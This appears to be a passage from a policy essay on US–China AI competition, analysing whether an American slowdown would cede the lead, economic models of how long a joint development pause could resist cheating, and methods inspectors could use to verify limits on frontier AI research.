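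Three senior Chinese figures responded to the November essays at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount", said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, according to a Free Press Journal report relaying the *South China Morning Post*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. That is a fair complaint about two companies that would help write the rules, though the same interests also drive market forces.

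Both men accepted some limits. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that developers may not know beforehand when a model will cross the limits set for it. That would make Gao's approach difficult, because a government can restrict a particular kind of system only if somebody recognises it in time.

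Chinese scientists have also signed more specific statements than the one of May 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Xue and other Chinese experts agreed with Bengio and other Western colleagues on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Amodei now wants Congress to enforce a similar rule. The disagreement between the two countries is therefore narrower than the word "fearmongering" suggests, and is more about slowing the whole field than about forbidding its most dangerous forms.

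Incident reporting looks like the easiest place to start. After their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong wants the two sides to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents they must report. Little seems to have happened since, and the officials expected to follow up did not appear to meet about it at the November Apec summit in Shenzhen.

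### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Opponents of pacing usually assume that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will carry on at the same speed and overtake them. An analyst writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, thinks this is mostly wrong, because much of China's speed comes from following American companies closely and learning from their models, techniques and training data.

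Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates, based on how computing power has related to model ability in the past, that this advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of 13 months. IFP also estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch AI found.

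If followers rely on learning from the leader's models, they would slow down when the leader did. For example, if American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change.

Limits on computing power would cost more of the lead, but less than one might think, because each step up in ability requires multiplying the computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months. If distillation always recovers half of the lead, the remaining lead in months is roughly

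$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3.25 \times \log_2 R,$$

where R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

| American advantage in computing power | Expected lead without distillation | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

On these assumptions, American companies could give up half their computing power for research and lose less than two months of their lead. The table is only an illustration, since it holds China's computing power constant and treats distillation as equally effective whatever the size of the lead.

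The evidence behind the estimate is limited. IFP had few experiments to judge how much distillation helps, and the seven-month gap depends on release dates. The ChinaTalk analyst adds about two months to that gap because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

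Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, Chinese competitors might still learn a good deal about programming from it. Customers have to see the code the model writes and the actions it takes on their machines, and they can test whether the code works. In a campaign disclosed in September, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. China may therefore be closest behind the United States in programming, which is the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement and the area where the United States would most like a margin of safety.

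The opposing view is that the American lead is too short to give up. Scher and colleagues (2025) expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up around six months into an American pause, and conclude that a halt must cover every country. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Neither estimate directly contradicts the ChinaTalk calculation. Holding back a finished model keeps rivals from using it, whereas a company that stops improving its models makes no progress while rivals keep learning from the ones it has already released.

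Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model from Texas A&M University, shows how long such a standstill might be safe. A follower's monthly progress has two parts, its own research, a, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap, G, each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn, so a follower six months behind needs longer than six months. In Gan's main example it needs 12 and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. The six months and the 12 are both assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan worked out the 81% from them. The model therefore explains how a slow catch-up could happen but does not show that it would.

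Gan's results also suggest that a rule binding only one country can backfire. One rule Gan tests makes researchers use an older model for AI research, much like Amodei's waiting period. In the scenario, which assumes the danger is very high, this rule lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68% if it has no rival. With a rival, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 87%, because the rule slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the less careful follower catches up. With a 12-month pause devoted to safety research, the chance is much lower, at 29%, but only if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the second. If both carry on to the end, it is 94%.

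### How long a joint pause could hold

A pause that binds both countries avoids the problem of the racing follower, but each must still believe it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan imagines that both stop making AI more capable for a planned 36 months while continuing safety research. The model makes these further assumptions:

- The follower starts six months behind.
- Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Doubling the speed of research takes four times the computing power, so the capacity for research doubles every year.
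- Both countries pay for monitoring. If m is the average number of findings a month that would expose a cheat, each pays 27m.
- When a country learns that the other has cheated, it restarts its own programme at once.

Each outcome has a value for the country concerned:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody finds out in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
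| It keeps the pause while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not. Let w be the number of months the rival has in which to find out. The chance of escaping detection is then $e^{-mw}$, and cheating does not pay if

$$1.0 + 2.2\,e^{-mw} \le 2.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad mw \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

Monitoring also reduces the benefit of keeping the pause. The pause is at least as good as racing only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, so m can be at most about 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the shortest acceptable window, 6.89 months. In a shorter window, deterring a cheat would take so much monitoring that racing would be better than keeping the pause.

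The window shrinks even though neither country is making progress, because both accumulate chips during the pause and a secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on neither country would agree to continue. Gan calls this the agreement's clock and calculates how various changes would affect it.

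| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower gets half as large a share of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
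| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

China's dependence on American progress therefore helps a joint pause last, as well as supporting the case for slowing down alone. A follower that does most of its own research keeps its speed as it approaches the leader, which leaves less time to respond. Reducing diffusion can still help if the follower cannot replace it with its own research. In that case, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time by nearly three months.

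Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the values in the payoff table without evidence, as the paper acknowledges, and assumed that monitoring is always truthful. The model also treats being overtaken temporarily as decisive, even though in the main example the leader still reaches the final stage of AI development before a follower that cheats from the first day, provided the leader restarts on schedule.

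The standard of deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, monitoring would have only a 32% chance of exposing cheating in time, which is enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that insisted on a 90% chance would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for. Real governments might well insist on that, since their security would depend on the result. The finding that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate seems robust, so a long pause, such as the five-year one proposed by the AI Futures Project, would need monitoring that gets better or cheaper.

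A country outside such an agreement could also cause it to end. Finke imagines a pact between the NATO members and China, and a non-signatory that acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveys sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume.

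### What inspectors could check

Gan's agreement depends on monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), presented at a workshop in Seoul in July, lists 28 methods that might be used, from whistleblowers to monitoring the factories that make AI chips. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, but Scher does not claim that one would be easy to verify.

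Known companies are the simplest case. Inspectors could work inside them full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could search a company's code for forbidden research and show inspectors only suspicious results, which would protect trade secrets. Companies could almost immediately start keeping records and having several employees vouch for their compliance. Amodei's embedded evaluators fit this approach well, and could probably tell whether Anthropic was keeping to its 14 days.

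Methods for inspecting the chips themselves are less ready for use. There are ideas for checking remotely whether a data centre is running a model for customers or training a new one, but most need substantial research first. However, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above $10^{24}$ operations and any group of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

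That limit would stop somebody from secretly training a frontier model, but not from secretly improving AI methods. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight of those chips. No known method could reliably find every set of chips that small. Secret research would still be limited, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need more computing power than is easy to hide. Inspectors could also examine the training code used in large, monitored data centres, so that nobody could use a secret discovery there unnoticed.

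Scher considers secret data centres run by a competent government the hardest problem. The best tools against them, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, already exist, and states could use both immediately. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families. He Jiankui's confidants had neither a reward nor a protected channel for reporting him, so such a scheme might make a difference.

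Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI, so for now inspectors would have a limited number of people to watch. But AI companies are trying to automate that research. A secret project today needs both rare experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research, it will need only the chips, and far fewer people will know enough to report it.
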